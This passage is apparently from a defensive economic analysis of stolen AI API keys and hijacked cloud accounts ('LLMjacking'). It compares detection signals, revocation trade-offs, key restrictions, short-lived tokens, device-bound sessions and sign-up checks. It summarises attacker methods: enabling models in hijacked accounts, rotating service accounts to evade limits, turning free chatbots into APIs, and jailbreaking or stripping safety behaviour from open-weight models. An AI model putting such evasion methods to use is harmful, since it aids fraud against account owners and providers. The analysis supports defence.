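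Activity in a new region is another warning sign. A company that has only ever used servers in Ireland looks suspicious if it starts twenty machines in Tokyo and São Paulo at once. EleKtra-Leak worked through many regions, which would have produced this pattern. A newly enabled service is suspicious for the same reason. Attackers often have to request access to Amazon's language models before they can use them, and Permiso found attackers making these requests.

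The kind of request can also reveal a thief. Entro saw someone use what appeared to be an ordinary web browser to send requests with a key meant for software. Another attacker first looked up how much the account spent. Wiz's *New Developments in LLM Hijacking Activity* describes a user who connected through a consumer privacy service and made many failed attempts to reach models.

These signals are valuable because they come early. The attackers in the Entro case checked which models were available before they tried to run one, so a provider that acted on the check could have cancelled the key before the theft cost anything. Monitoring usage volume reveals a theft only after the thief has started running up charges.

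Logging can deter attackers even if nobody reads the logs. Ian Ahl of Permiso told Krebs that some attackers avoid accounts that record prompts, so those accounts are worthless to them.

### Why a relay is easier to notice than a small attack

Whether a theft stands out depends on the size of the account as well as the size of the theft. Suppose a company usually spends $1,000 a day on a language model, give or take $100, and gets an alert when a day's spending is $300 above normal. A relay that uses $500 an hour on the company's key sets off the alert in about 36 minutes. An attacker who runs one hacking agent at $8 an hour, the rate in the AI Security Institute's network test, adds $192 a day and may never set it off.

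In an account that normally spends $6 a day, the same agent would multiply the bill by 33. Attackers who want to stay unnoticed therefore do best with a key to a large, busy account, and those accounts also have the highest caps.

A relay's traffic also differs from its host's in content and timing. Its prompts come from hundreds of strangers writing in several languages at all hours about unrelated subjects, while the owner's software may send the same kind of request all day. The Permiso case fits this pattern. Attackers from a dozen networks tried the key for about six weeks, and AWS cut off access to the models only after one of them sent thousands of prompts. But this was one key in one test account, with no normal business traffic to obscure the attackers' activity.

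Providers that examine prompts have a better chance of catching small attacks, because an agent that breaks into a company's network sends unusual requests, even if only a few. But the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates still used one stolen key for about three weeks. Content checks also produce false alarms, because security staff who test their employers' networks make many of the same requests as criminals.

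### The cost of false alarms

Only a small fraction of keys are stolen, so automatic revocation would cut off many honest customers unless the detector is very precise. Suppose a provider has a million active keys, and thieves start to misuse 100 of them each day. A detector that looks only for sudden jumps in volume catches 90% of the thefts, but on any given day 1% of honest customers also have a jump because they've launched a product or started a large job. The detector produces 90 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 is a theft.

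Suppose that cancelling an honest customer's key costs that customer $500 in lost business and staff time, and that each unstopped theft produces a $4,000 bill. Cancelling every flagged key would then prevent at most $360,000 in bills a day but cost honest customers $5 million.

The provider could require a second signal, such as traffic from a new region, that also catches 90% of thefts and flags 1% of honest keys. If the signals are independent, requiring both catches 81 thefts and flags 100 honest customers. But they probably aren't independent, since a company that launches a product abroad will have more traffic and a new region on the same day. If a tenth of the honest customers who trigger the first signal also trigger the second, the number of false alarms rises to 1,000.

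| Invented example, per day | Thefts caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are thefts | Bills prevented, at most | Damage to honest customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% | $360,000 | $5 million |
| Two independent signals | 81 | 100 | 45% | $324,000 | $50,000 |
| Two overlapping signals | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% | $324,000 | $500,000 |

With overlapping signals, automatic cancellation still does more harm than good. The comparison favors cancellation, because supplying $4,000 of billed usage may cost the provider only $1,500. The provider could have staff check each alert before canceling. At ten minutes per alert, the 1,081 daily alerts would take about 180 hours, or the full working day of 23 people, and thieves would keep spending while their alerts waited for review.

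A milder response might be better than either. The provider could temporarily cap a flagged key at its usual level of spending and ask the owner to confirm the increase. A false alarm might then cost an honest customer $20 instead of $500. At that rate, the 1,000 false alarms would cost $20,000 a day, and most of the thieves could steal very little. The cap wouldn't stop an attacker who already stays within the account's usual level.

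This arithmetic also explains why providers are more willing to cancel keys they find in public. A working key on a public page has almost certainly leaked, so cancelling it is rarely a mistake. Owners don't always agree. In *API key disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, an employee explained that the company's security team routinely disables leaked keys and conceded this could be frustrating. In *Service Account API keys Disappearing*, a customer insisted that keys had vanished from a live product although nobody had exposed them. Another user suggested creating three keys and using only one. If only that one disappeared, the customer was unknowingly leaking it. It is unclear from the thread who was right, but a business in that position loses its service either way.

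### What providers have published about enforcement

Providers describe how they respond to stolen access, but they publish very little evidence of how well those responses work. Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in every case in its September 2026 report and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. But the report gives no detection rate, and a selection of notable cases isn't enough to calculate one.

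Okta reports that some AI providers detect account theft, log the affected users out automatically and remove their payment cards. It doesn't name the providers or say how often or how quickly they do this. Logging users out invalidates stolen session tokens. Removing the card also lowers the cap C, because the thief can no longer buy credit and can use only what is left in the account.

AWS, Google and OpenAI describe how they handle leaked or stolen keys but give no detection rate. To judge these controls, outsiders would need to know how many thefts each provider confirmed in a year, how long thieves had been using the keys, who noticed first, and how many honest customers the provider cut off by mistake. Customers could use yearly totals and median times to compare providers. Attackers would learn little from them, though providers may fear that such figures would help attackers choose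 a target.

Intruders may also keep their access after a defender decides to revoke it. Vectra AI's *The credentials were rotated. They still worked* describes an intrusion in early 2026 in which the security company Aqua replaced its credentials but missed some. Another security firm reconstructed the events and estimated that one automation token remained usable for about 20 days afterwards, though it says this figure is unverified. Intruders who expect to lose an account soon often arrange replacements, so cancelling one credential may interrupt an operation without ending it.

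### Which responses are fast enough

In the earlier invented example, a thief has $100 in costs and uses a stolen credential to run up $500 an hour in charges. The thief recovers those costs after 12 minutes of personal use, two hours of resale or ten hours of mining. The table compares these times with the documented responses, assuming each thief ran up charges at the same rate.

| Response | Time between first misuse and the block | Own use pays? | Resale pays? | Mining pays? |
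|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI key on GitHub, at GitHub's stated speed | None | No | No | No |
| AWS quarantine, Unit 42 test | None, for the actions it blocks | No | No | No |
| AWS quarantine, Codatus test, if misuse begins after 6 minutes | 4.4 to 8.9 hours | Yes | Yes | No |
| AWS block on model use, Permiso test | 35 hours from the surge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stolen key in Anthropic's report | About 3 weeks | Yes | Yes | Yes |

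Theft became unprofitable for everyone only when the response came before the first misuse. Google reported 500,000 calls in under eight hours, and that activity also lasted much longer than a reseller needs.

The actual rate of spending matters too. Permiso's attacker used only about $100 an hour, so a relay that charged a tenth of list price would have taken in about $350 over the 35 hours. After $100 in costs, the relay would still have made about $250, while a miner would have taken in only $70 and lost money.

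Thieves who gather leaked keys from GitHub have much lower costs than $100, and these are the thieves whom the leaked-key tests attract. If a working key costs $5 to find and operate, a reseller who spends $500 an hour breaks even after six minutes and someone who uses the model themselves after 36 seconds. No provider that waits for signs of misuse is likely to be that fast. Against these thieves, cancelling the key before they reach it is worth far more than spotting them afterwards, and on GitHub the provider has perhaps one to five minutes to do it. (Comparitech's *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute* is at the short end of that range.)

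Slower detection can still work against buyers of credentials if a rate limit caps their spending. With a limit of $50 an hour instead of $500, a reseller with $100 in costs needs 20 hours to break even. The quarantine in the Codatus test would then leave the reseller with a loss of $55 to $78, depending on how quickly it took effect. Someone who would otherwise have paid list price would still come out $120 to $345 ahead.

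## Key scoping and short-lived credentials

Revoking a stolen key after a thief has started using it usually comes too late to prevent a profit, so owners do better to limit in advance what the key can do. Scoping restricts a key to certain services, models, projects or network addresses, and an expiry time limits how long it works. A network restriction removes most of a key's value to a buyer, but limiting the key to one popular model barely reduces it. These limits don't help much if the thief controls the account itself.

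### What each restriction takes from a thief

| Restriction | Effect in the cost model | What a thief can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Service | Cuts the billed value B to zero if the key excludes AI models | Use the services it allows |
| Model | Changes the spending rate s, and v if few people want the model | Use the allowed model at full speed |
| Project | Keeps s and the cap C within one project's limits | Use up that project's allowance |
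| Network address | Cuts B to zero outside the owner's network | Use the key from a machine inside the network |
| Expiry time | Puts a ceiling on the lifetime T | Use the key until it expires |

To set a network restriction, the owner gives the provider an allowlist of addresses, and the provider refuses requests from anywhere else. Okta notes that an allowlist also stops a thief from using a copied session token. Criminals can route their traffic through a computer in the victim's city, which may fool a system that looks for logins from unlikely places, but an allowlist still blocks them because that computer's address isn't on it.

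Network restrictions also make stolen keys more expensive for every buyer. In the earlier invented example, one listed key in five works and a working key costs $50. If the owners of half the working keys add an allowlist, only one listed key in ten is usable, and the cost rises to $100. With the example's other figures unchanged, a reseller then needs three hours to break even instead of two. If nine in ten owners add one, a usable key costs $500 and breaking even takes 11 hours. Allowlists therefore also protect owners who don't use them, but not by much until most owners do.

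Allowlists would repeatedly lock out staff who travel and cloud programs whose addresses change. Google also lets owners restrict a key to certain websites or apps, but Truffle Security describes the website restriction as bypassable, so it is a poor substitute for an allowlist.

Restricting a key to certain models, which Sugue says Google recommends, helps mainly when the owner needs only a cheap model. Suppose the rate limit is a million tokens a minute. A thief can run up $600 an hour in charges on a model that costs $10 per million tokens, but only $30 an hour on one that costs 50 cents. A reseller who has $100 in costs and charges a tenth of list price breaks even after 1 hour 40 minutes on the expensive model and after 33 hours on the cheap one. If the owner needs the expensive model, the restriction doesn't reduce the reseller's income, since most customers want that model.

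Even restricting a key to the cheap model can fail, because some relays substitute one model for another. A relay that passes off the 50-cent model as the $10 one and charges $1 per million tokens takes in $60 an hour. It breaks even after the same 1 hour 40 minutes if its customers don't notice.

These estimates are inferred from how the restrictions work. Okta recommends usage caps and allowlists but doesn't give figures for how much they reduce losses, and there seems to be no published study of that reduction or of what restricted keys sell for. Researchers could test the effect by leaking decoy keys with different restrictions and recording how long thieves keep trying each kind.

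### When the thief controls the account

A key's restrictions are settings in the owner's account. Someone with enough control of the account can change them or create a new key without them.

Google and Mandiant found intruders doing this in 2026, including in the cases mentioned earlier where the victim had never activated a language model service. Marc David names Amazon's Bedrock and the Gemini API as examples of services the intruders turned on. The Hacker News reports that the intruders also used stolen employee credentials to generate new access keys, which got them around multi-factor authentication. Restricting every AI key it owned, or having none, would not have made a company safer from these intrusions.

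According to Google's instructions, creating a Gemini key requires permission to create keys, enable the service and set up a service account. Google suggests the Project Editor role, which grants all three permissions and also lets its holder change the restrictions on existing keys. A thief who steals a credential with that role can therefore enable Gemini and create a key for it without finding any of the victim's existing keys.

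A thief who controls the account can also replace keys for almost nothing. TechRadar quotes Google's description of an attacker who got around rate limits by continually creating and deleting service accounts while checking the victim's billing page. With a $200 cap on each key, an outsider in the earlier example had to spend $2,000 to get $4,000 of use. An intruder who controls the account pays $100 for the first credential and creates the rest without buying them. Only a limit on the whole account would stop this, and the intruder may be able to remove that limit too.

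Account owners may have little time to react. Sysdig describes an attacker who found AWS credentials in publicly accessible storage and gained higher privileges in less than ten minutes. The attacker then compromised 19 identities in the account, used Amazon's language models and started GPU machines to train a model. Rankiteo's *AWS and Operation Bizarre Bazaar Victims* relays a similar case from FortiGuard Labs, a security research group, in which the attacker used a stolen administrator key to create a new user and subscribe the victim to expensive models. In some such cases, attackers also created separate keys for the models. Cancelling the administrator key wouldn't by itself remove the new user.

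Restricting the cloud credential is more useful. AWS points out that an attacker can misuse its models only after gaining control of an identity with the necessary permissions. A program that stores customers' photographs doesn't need permission to run a language model or create users. The large cloud providers also let a company forbid a service across its whole organisation, which an intruder in a single project can't undo. Forbidding language models has almost no downside for a company that doesn't use them, and it could make the credential unprofitable to steal for its computing. In the earlier example, a thief who could only mine would lose money on the $4,000 of charges.

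Google also advises companies to treat any unauthorised activation of a language model service as a critical security incident, according to Sugue. Most companies turn on a given service only a few times, so these alerts should be rare enough for staff to check each one. CyberInsider's *LLMjacking attacks escalate* reports that in 2024 Sysdig had already seen attackers move from using models that victims had enabled to enabling models themselves.

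### How old Google keys became Gemini keys

Sometimes a key becomes more powerful after its owner has published it. For over a decade, Google told developers that API keys for services such as Maps were not secrets and instructed them to paste a key into a web page. These keys mainly identified which project to bill. Google later accepted the same type of key for Gemini, where it works like a password.

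New Google API keys were unrestricted by default, so each one worked for every service enabled in its project, including any enabled later. Suppose a company put a Maps key on its website, and three years later a developer turned on Gemini in the same project. Anyone who copied the key from the website could then run Gemini at the company's expense and read its uploaded files. Google didn't warn owners that their keys had gained this access.

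Truffle Security searched a public archive of web pages to find the 2,863 exposed keys it reported to Google. The keys' owners included large financial institutions, security companies and Google. One of Google's keys had been on a public page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed.

These keys had been worthless to an LLMjacker and became valuable even though the pages containing them hadn't changed. They also cost almost nothing to collect. If each key allowed $250 of use a month, now the lowest cap for paying Gemini customers, together they would have supplied about $716,000 a month. Some customers reported losses much larger than $250. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* mentions a developer who reported a $1 million bill and a small Canadian business that reported one for $10,000, besides the $82,000 case described earlier.

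Google at first replied that the keys were working as intended. A week later, after seeing examples from its own websites, it reclassified the problem as a bug. On 7 May 2026 it began blocking unrestricted keys that had long been unused, and on 19 June, almost seven months after Truffle Security's report, it stopped accepting any unrestricted key for Gemini. Customers who create a key in Google's cloud console now have to choose at least one restriction, and new keys from AI Studio, its site for Gemini developers, work only for Gemini by default.

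Google also planned to reject all older-style Gemini keys, including restricted ones, in September 2026. Its documentation still describes this as a future step, so it's unclear whether the change happened on time.

The June change should prevent most repeats of the Maps problem, because a key with a fixed list of services doesn't gain access to new ones when someone enables them. It does little about the theft of keys that were always meant for Gemini. Even a key that works only with Gemini gives an LLMjacker everything they wanted. To make a stolen Gemini key worthless to a buyer, the owner still has to add a network restriction, which is optional.

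### Tokens that expire within the hour

An expiry time limits how long a stolen credential works, even if nobody notices the theft. OAuth, a widely used standard for granting access, gives a program an access token for making requests and a refresh token to exchange for a new access token when the old one expires. Okta examined tokens of a common format in its infostealer logs and found that most had been valid for between a few minutes and an hour.

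A one-hour access token stolen at a random moment has half an hour left on average, which is worth $250 at a list price of $500 an hour. After $100 in costs, a reseller who keeps a tenth of that value loses $75, while someone who would otherwise have paid list price saves $150. These figures apply only if the thief starts using the token immediately. A token in an infostealer log will usually have expired before anyone can sell it, so short lifetimes hinder the trade in stolen credentials more than they hinder an intruder who is already active.

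Most of this protection disappears if the thief also gets the refresh token, which can supply new access tokens until it expires or someone revokes it. Okta notes that malware can steal refresh tokens too, and recommends storing them in a password manager or the operating system's secure store. It also recommends proof of possession, which makes an access token useless without a second secret that the program keeps.

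Programs on servers can access Claude without a stored key. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes how a program can prove its identity with a signed token from a system its owner already uses, such as AWS or GitHub. Anthropic checks the signed token against rules the owner has set and returns a short-lived token for Claude. Because the owner has no permanent key, they can't accidentally publish one in public code, where thieves search for keys.

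An intruder on a server that uses short-lived tokens can still request new ones, but only while they control the server. This would matter in an attack like Shai-Hulud 2, where most of the infected machines were servers that build and test code. If those servers had used short-lived tokens, the malware might have taken a token that soon expired instead of a key that could work for months.

Enterprise DNA reports that Anthropic's system became generally available on 17 June 2026 and that its tokens last only minutes. The system is optional, and if an owner adopts it but leaves the old keys active, those keys could still be stolen. According to *Your AI Agent Doesn't Need an API Key*, owners can disable API keys for a whole workspace.

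AWS has long offered something similar, called roles, which give programs temporary credentials. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* advises customers to use roles for all work with Amazon's models. But expiry does little to stop an intruder who has permission to issue new credentials. The Hacker News reports that some intruders used this permission to generate temporary credentials for more powerful service accounts.

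### Sessions tied to one computer

Browsers usually keep session tokens in cookies, small pieces of data they send back to a website with each request. Device Bound Session Credentials, a system Google developed for Chrome, makes copied cookies much less useful. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, explain that Chrome creates a private key inside the computer's security chip, where malware can't copy it. The website issues short-lived cookies, and Chrome must prove it holds the key to get new ones. A thief who copies the cookies can use them until they expire but can't renew them.

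A thief whose malware is still running on the victim's computer could presumably use the account from there. That takes much more work per victim than copying files from thousands of machines and selling them in bulk, so it raises the operating cost.

| What the thief takes | What it provides | How long it works |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API key | Model use from anywhere, unless restricted | Until someone cancels it |
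| OAuth access token | Whatever the token allows | Often minutes to an hour |
| OAuth refresh token | New access tokens | Until it expires or someone revokes it |
| Control of a server with workload identity | New short-lived tokens | While the thief controls the server |
| Copied device-bound cookies | The user's account | Until the cookies expire |
| Control of a computer with a device-bound session | The account, through that computer | While the thief controls the computer and the session lasts |

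Ackerman and colleagues report "a significant reduction in session theft" among protected sessions but give no figure. Some of the reduction could come from thieves moving to accounts without the protection.

Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced in May that the protection was on by default for business customers who use Chrome on Windows, and that their administrators can't turn it off. It is also available to people with personal accounts. Over 90% of the Google session tokens in Okta's logs had not expired, so there are many stolen sessions that the protection could make useless.

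Device binding on a Google account does less to protect AI accounts at other companies. Someone who signs in to an AI service with a Google account normally gets a separate session from that service, and a thief can copy that session unless the service also supports device binding. Ackerman and colleagues say Google is working on a way to tie the two sessions to the same key.

| Control | Status in late 2026 | On by default? |
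|---|---|---|
| Gemini keys limited to Gemini | Available | Yes, for new keys from AI Studio |
| Network restrictions on Google keys | Available | No |
| Workload identity for Claude | Generally available since June | No |
| Device-bound Google sessions in Chrome on Windows | Generally available since May | Yes, for business customers |
| Device-bound sessions on other websites | Each site has to add support | No |

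Other websites have only begun to adopt Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC). In August, TechSpot's *Chrome's new security feature could make stolen session cookies virtually useless* (2026) reported that the feature worked for only some Chrome users and that it was unclear whether related browsers would add it. In September, Lock's *Experimental support for Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) in ASP.NET Core* (2026) described support in ASP.NET Core, Microsoft's software for building websites, as still experimental.

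Report URI, a security monitoring service, was one of the first sites outside Google to offer device binding to every user. Helme (2026) says in *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login* that the work took just under four months and that 67.7% of active sessions were bound to a device by late September. He warns that the site's users probably don't have typical browsers, because most are developers and security professionals.

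If an AI company bound the same share of its sessions to devices, stolen sessions would become more expensive but wouldn't disappear. By the earlier estimate, a buyer who chose only the logs with Anthropic tokens would pay about $25 for each of the 164 unexpired tokens. If 67.7% of those sessions had been bound to a device, about 53 would still have been usable elsewhere, at about $76 each. With the operating costs and spending rate from the invented example, a reseller would then break even after about two and a half hours instead of one and a half.

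## Sign-up checks and the attacker's substitutes

If network restrictions and short-lived tokens made usable stolen keys scarce, attackers could still open fake accounts to collect free credit, use software that turns a free chatbot into an API, run an open-weight model on a rented machine, or pay list price for inference. Sign-up checks can make fake accounts expensive, but an attacker who needs only a little inference still has several cheap options. Controls on keys therefore protect the keys' owners much better than they protect the victims of attacks that use the inference.

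### Fake accounts and free credit

At Poison Claude's prices, $100 of free credit resells for $5 to $15, so a fake account has to cost less than that to be worth opening.

Startup credit is worth far more. Kirk lists maximum awards of $350,000 from Google and $100,000 from Anthropic. At the same resale prices, the Google award would bring in $17,500 to $52,500, the same as 3,500 ordinary accounts. Startups have to apply, which gives the provider a chance to examine them, but an award this large could justify spending weeks on a fraudulent application. It isn't clear how often fraudsters obtain these awards. The relay Ecomagent claimed to run on startup credit, and an example in its documentation pointed to Google's platform, but none of the replies Okta received when it tested the service pointed there.

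Okta also studied an AI video company that offers free trials and counted more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts from 251 internet addresses. Its technical report dates them from 1 June 2023 to 1 July 2026, an average of 93 a day. Kirk's article gives the period as one month in 2026, or about 3,500 a day. A mistyped year would explain the difference, because 1 June to 1 July 2026 is one month.

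Whichever dating is correct, the fraudsters made an average of 418 attempts per address, which is a crude method. A limit of five sign-ups per address would have let through at most 1,255. Neither page gives the number of successful attempts, and the count may omit fraudsters who spread their sign-ups over more addresses.

Buyers of these accounts also get cheated. One seller asked $40 for a new account at the video company, claiming it would outlast a hacked one and turn into a paid membership after the trial. Okta found that the membership was a ruse and that the seller had a history of defrauding customers.

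### Free chatbots turned into APIs

Many companies offer free inference only through a website or an app. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied open-source projects that repackage this free access as an API so that other software can use it. One project they mention turned the customer-support chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle into a programming assistant.

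The researchers started with 100 projects found by hand, of which 76 fitted their definition. A project had to obtain free inference from a web or app product, offer an API of its own, and pass requests and answers between the two. They excluded projects that relied only on paid subscriptions, official developer APIs or models on the user's own computer. They then ran 24 searches on GitHub, which returned 5,181 projects, and screened the code with software and a language model. This left 510, of which a manual check confirmed 507. Merging these with the original 76 and removing duplicates gave 513.

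They also checked 100 of the rejected projects and found two that belonged in the study. At that rate, the screening would have missed about 90 of the roughly 4,500 it rejected, although two cases are too few for a firm estimate.

The 513 projects used 64 services in total, and just over half of the projects used at least one of DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen and ChatGPT. Developers created 93.0% of the projects in 2026, including 41 in July and 84 in October. The researchers traced 1,588 paths from a project's API to a free service. On 304 of these (19.1%), the software selected or rotated accounts, which lets someone with several accounts use up each one's free allowance in turn. Of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could get, 58 explicitly prohibited at least one of the practices involved.

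The number of projects is a poor measure of how much inference people take this way. The median project had one star, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, and ten projects had 89.0% of all the stars. Of the 199 projects that the researchers could follow for three full months after the month of creation, 55% had no further changes. The 93.0% also isn't a growth rate, because the search couldn't find projects that their owners had already deleted.

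Most of the paths had no account rotation, and many users may connect only one free account of their own to a program they like. That breaks the terms of most services but costs the provider little. But bulk abuse also occurs: Hou and colleagues cite a report by Stytch, which makes login software, that attackers opened thousands of accounts at the AI coding service Kilo Code to claim free credit, then resold the accounts or the access.

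The use of free services and LLMjacking both grew in 2026, and most of the tighter controls on keys are recent or optional. Higher demand for inference therefore explains the growth more simply than people turning to free services because stolen keys had become harder to use.

### What happened when providers attacked the account market

Nobody has published a measurement of how the price of fake AI accounts changes when a provider tightens its sign-up checks. Two older studies measured this for Twitter and Google accounts.

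For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought about 121,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, with Twitter's permission. The median price was 4 cents per account. Accounts with a confirmed email address cost an average of $47 per thousand, compared with $30 for those without, so email confirmation added less than two cents to the price of an account.

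Twitter then suspended an estimated 95% of the accounts these sellers had registered, including unsold stock. Asking prices did not noticeably rise, but when the researchers immediately bought another 14,067 accounts, 90% were already suspended. At 4 cents per account, a working one therefore cost about 40 cents. Two weeks later, 54% of newly purchased accounts were suspended, and the cost of a working account had fallen to about 9 cents, still about twice what it was before the suspensions. Buyers whose sellers replaced suspended accounts would have paid less.

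*Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy, 2014) is a similar study of Google accounts that had passed a phone check. Prices fell by 30% to 40% as sellers began to use free internet phone numbers and short-lived numbers from India and Indonesia. In January, Google blocked some of the internet numbers and allowed others to verify only one account each. Prices then returned to their earlier level.

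Sellers soon adapted. The study's slides, *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* by Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, report that one carrier's share of the phone numbers had fallen from 80% to 12% by April. Some sellers had moved to internet phone services that the researchers hadn't seen before.

| | Twitter | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's action | Suspended the sellers' accounts | Restricted internet phone numbers and some carriers |
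| Price before | Median of 4 cents | 30–40% below its earlier level |
| Price after | No noticeable rise, but about 40 cents per working account | Back to its earlier level |
| How long it lasted | About 9 cents per working account two weeks later | Sellers were using new phone services within about three months |

Google later described its result somewhat more favorably than the study did. In *New research*, a post on the company's security blog, Thomas and Bursztein (2015) write that Google made accounts 30% to 40% more expensive. According to the study, Google only reversed a price drop of that size. The post also gives a 2015 price of about $170 per thousand accounts. This is within the study's range of $85 to $500 for phone-verified accounts, so the market doesn't seem to have collapsed again, but the post doesn't specify which kind of account it priced.

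Lawsuits haven't had a lasting effect either. In December 2023, Microsoft sued Storm-1152, a group that had created and sold 750 million fake email accounts. Okta reports that the group later re-formed and that Microsoft sued again in July 2024.

Price changes of this size matter to a spammer, who needs thousands of accounts and earns little from each, but they would barely affect someone who collects free AI credit. At their peak, the Twitter suspensions added about 36 cents to the cost of a working account, or 7% of the $5 that $100 of credit brings in at the lowest resale price. A check would have to add between $5 and $15 per account to make collecting that credit unprofitable.

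### Phone checks, identity checks and passkeys

Phone checks add little to the cost of a fake account in most countries. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports what sellers charge to receive the text message that a website sends to verify a new account. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers need photo ID. It was 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in Britain and 8 cents in Russia. A provider that accepts numbers from any country therefore gets little more protection than the cheapest country offers.

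Some of these verifications fail. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large seller's phone numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. At 26 cents a try, a 21% success rate would raise the cost of a verified account to $1.24, still well below $5.

OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?* says that customers no longer need a phone number to open an account, but do need one to create their first API key. Placing the check there is sensible because it spares people who only want to chat. Phone checks can cost the provider money. Okta describes fraudsters who open accounts just to trigger text messages to premium-rate numbers and collect part of the charge.

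Identity checks are much harder to pass in bulk. In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some customers for a government ID and a live selfie, and the policy covers free and paid consumer accounts, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. OpenAI introduced a check for organisations that want its most advanced models. Singh (2025) reported that each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, or about four a year.

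A rule like that limits the number of accounts and raises their price. Suppose a fraudster pays strangers $20 each to pass the check. The fraudster then loses at least $5 on an account with $100 of credit. But a $25,000 startup award, the smallest that Okta says Anthropic offers, would bring in $1,250 to $3,750. The same check would hardly discourage anyone from applying for an award under false pretenses.

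Sign-up checks burden honest customers. Anthropic doesn't accept photocopies, student cards or digital driving licences, and its contractor Persona collects and holds the ID and selfie. OpenAI lists expired, blurry and cropped documents among the common reasons checks fail. Anthropic lets people try again after a technical failure, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*. Privacy advocates worry about AI companies gathering identity data from millions of people. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that Anthropic hasn't disclosed what share of users it will check.

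Whether a sign-up check is worth the burden on customers depends on how much free credit the provider gives away. Hou and colleagues cite an analysis by the payments company Stripe, which suspected multi-account abuse in 7.4% of customer sign-ups at AI companies. Suppose a provider with that rate gets 100,000 sign-ups and gives each one $100 of credit, which costs $37.50 to supply. An identity check that stopped all 7,400 fake accounts would save $277,500. If 5% of the 92,600 honest customers gave up at the check, and each would have been worth $50, the provider would lose $231,500, so the check would just about pay for itself. With $10 of credit, the check would save only $27,750, and the provider would do better to accept the fraud.

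A provider can also offer less credit, or release it gradually as a customer builds up a history. Honest customers lose some free use but don't have to show their passports.

Okta, which sells passkey support, recommends passkeys instead. A passkey is a login secret stored on a device, which the user typically unlocks with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. Okta argues that requiring one at sign-up would make bulk registration uneconomic, and says it has not seen passkeys in any sign-up fraud it tracks. That absence is weak evidence, because fraudsters have no reason to use passkeys where sites don't require them. Passkeys protect well against stolen passwords, but one device can hold passkeys for many accounts, so they don't show that each account belongs to a different person. OpenAI offers them to secure existing accounts.

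| Check | Cost to a fraudster | Burden on honest customers |
|---|---|---|
| Phone code | 8 cents in Russia to $4.93 in Japan, on average | Need a phone number |
| Government ID and selfie | No published price | Must share sensitive data, and some valid IDs don't qualify |
| Passkey at sign-up | No published price | Need a suitable device and a way to recover the account |

None of these checks stops someone who steals a key, because the key's owner has already passed them. Stricter sign-up checks may make stolen keys more valuable, since they remove a competing source of cheap inference. One company's checks also don't cover accounts at another. For example, an ID check on Anthropic's consumer accounts wouldn't have affected Poison Claude, which used Amazon accounts.

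### Open-weight models and falling prices

An attacker who can't steal inference or get it free may be able to wait until it's cheap. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the cost of hacking falls at the same rate, an intrusion that costs $400 in inference today will cost about $31 in a year.

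Falling prices shorten the time during which theft saves money on a particular job. In the earlier invented example, a stolen credential costs $100 to buy and operate. It saves $300 on a $400 job today, but after about six and a half months the job would cost less than $100 at the regular price. A $4,000 job would take about 17 months to reach that point. Waiting can also save as much as using a relay. Relays now charge 5% to 15% of the regular price, and at Epoch AI's rate, regular prices would fall to 15% of their current level in 9 months and to 5% in 14 months.

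Theft is therefore worthwhile mainly for people who need the newest models or a lot of inference, and there will always be some people who do. Attackers may also respond to lower prices by attempting more attacks, so their total spending, and the amount they could save by stealing, might not fall.

Falling prices also weaken spending caps. With a $200 cap, a stolen key covers two and a half intrusions at $80 each. A year later, after a 13-fold fall in price, it would cover about 32. The owner's loss and a reseller's income would be the same, but an attacker could use the key to do far more damage to other people.

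An attacker can avoid providers altogether by running an open-weight model. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated that these models trail the best closed models by six to seven months. The lag matters little against a badly maintained server with well-known flaws, but it matters more against a careful company, which may have used the newest models to find and fix its weaknesses by the time an open-weight model can exploit them.

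A ten-hour attempt with an open-weight model costs $10 to $80 at the earlier estimate of $1 to $8 an hour for a rented machine. That is no more than the commercial model cost in the AI Security Institute's network test. If the open-weight model is good enough for the job, the attacker has no financial reason to spend $100 on a stolen credential for one attempt.

Such an attacker could still save money by stealing computing power. Even if every API key had a network restriction, cloud credentials would keep their value, because a thief can use a hijacked account to run an open-weight model on ordinary rented machines. Google Cloud's new spending caps don't cover those machines.

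Bitsight found a sharp rise in forum discussion of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's, which is some evidence that skilled criminals are turning to them. But Pogorelec gives no figure for the rise, and part of it probably reflects the 45% growth in all AI discussion on the forums. People may also discuss models they don't use, and those who mention DeepSeek may be using the company's own paid service rather than running its models themselves.

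Price doesn't seem to be the main reason criminals choose open-weight models. Members of Russian- and Chinese-language forums rank models by how readily they comply with requests, and some remove a model's safety behaviour themselves. By running a model on a rented machine, they also avoid a provider's logs and bans. Jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) was still the biggest topic and grew by about three-quarters, so plenty of criminals evidently still use models that refuse some requests. A criminal who moves to an open-weight model to avoid refusals would probably have done so no matter how easy it was to steal keys.

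### How much displacement offsets

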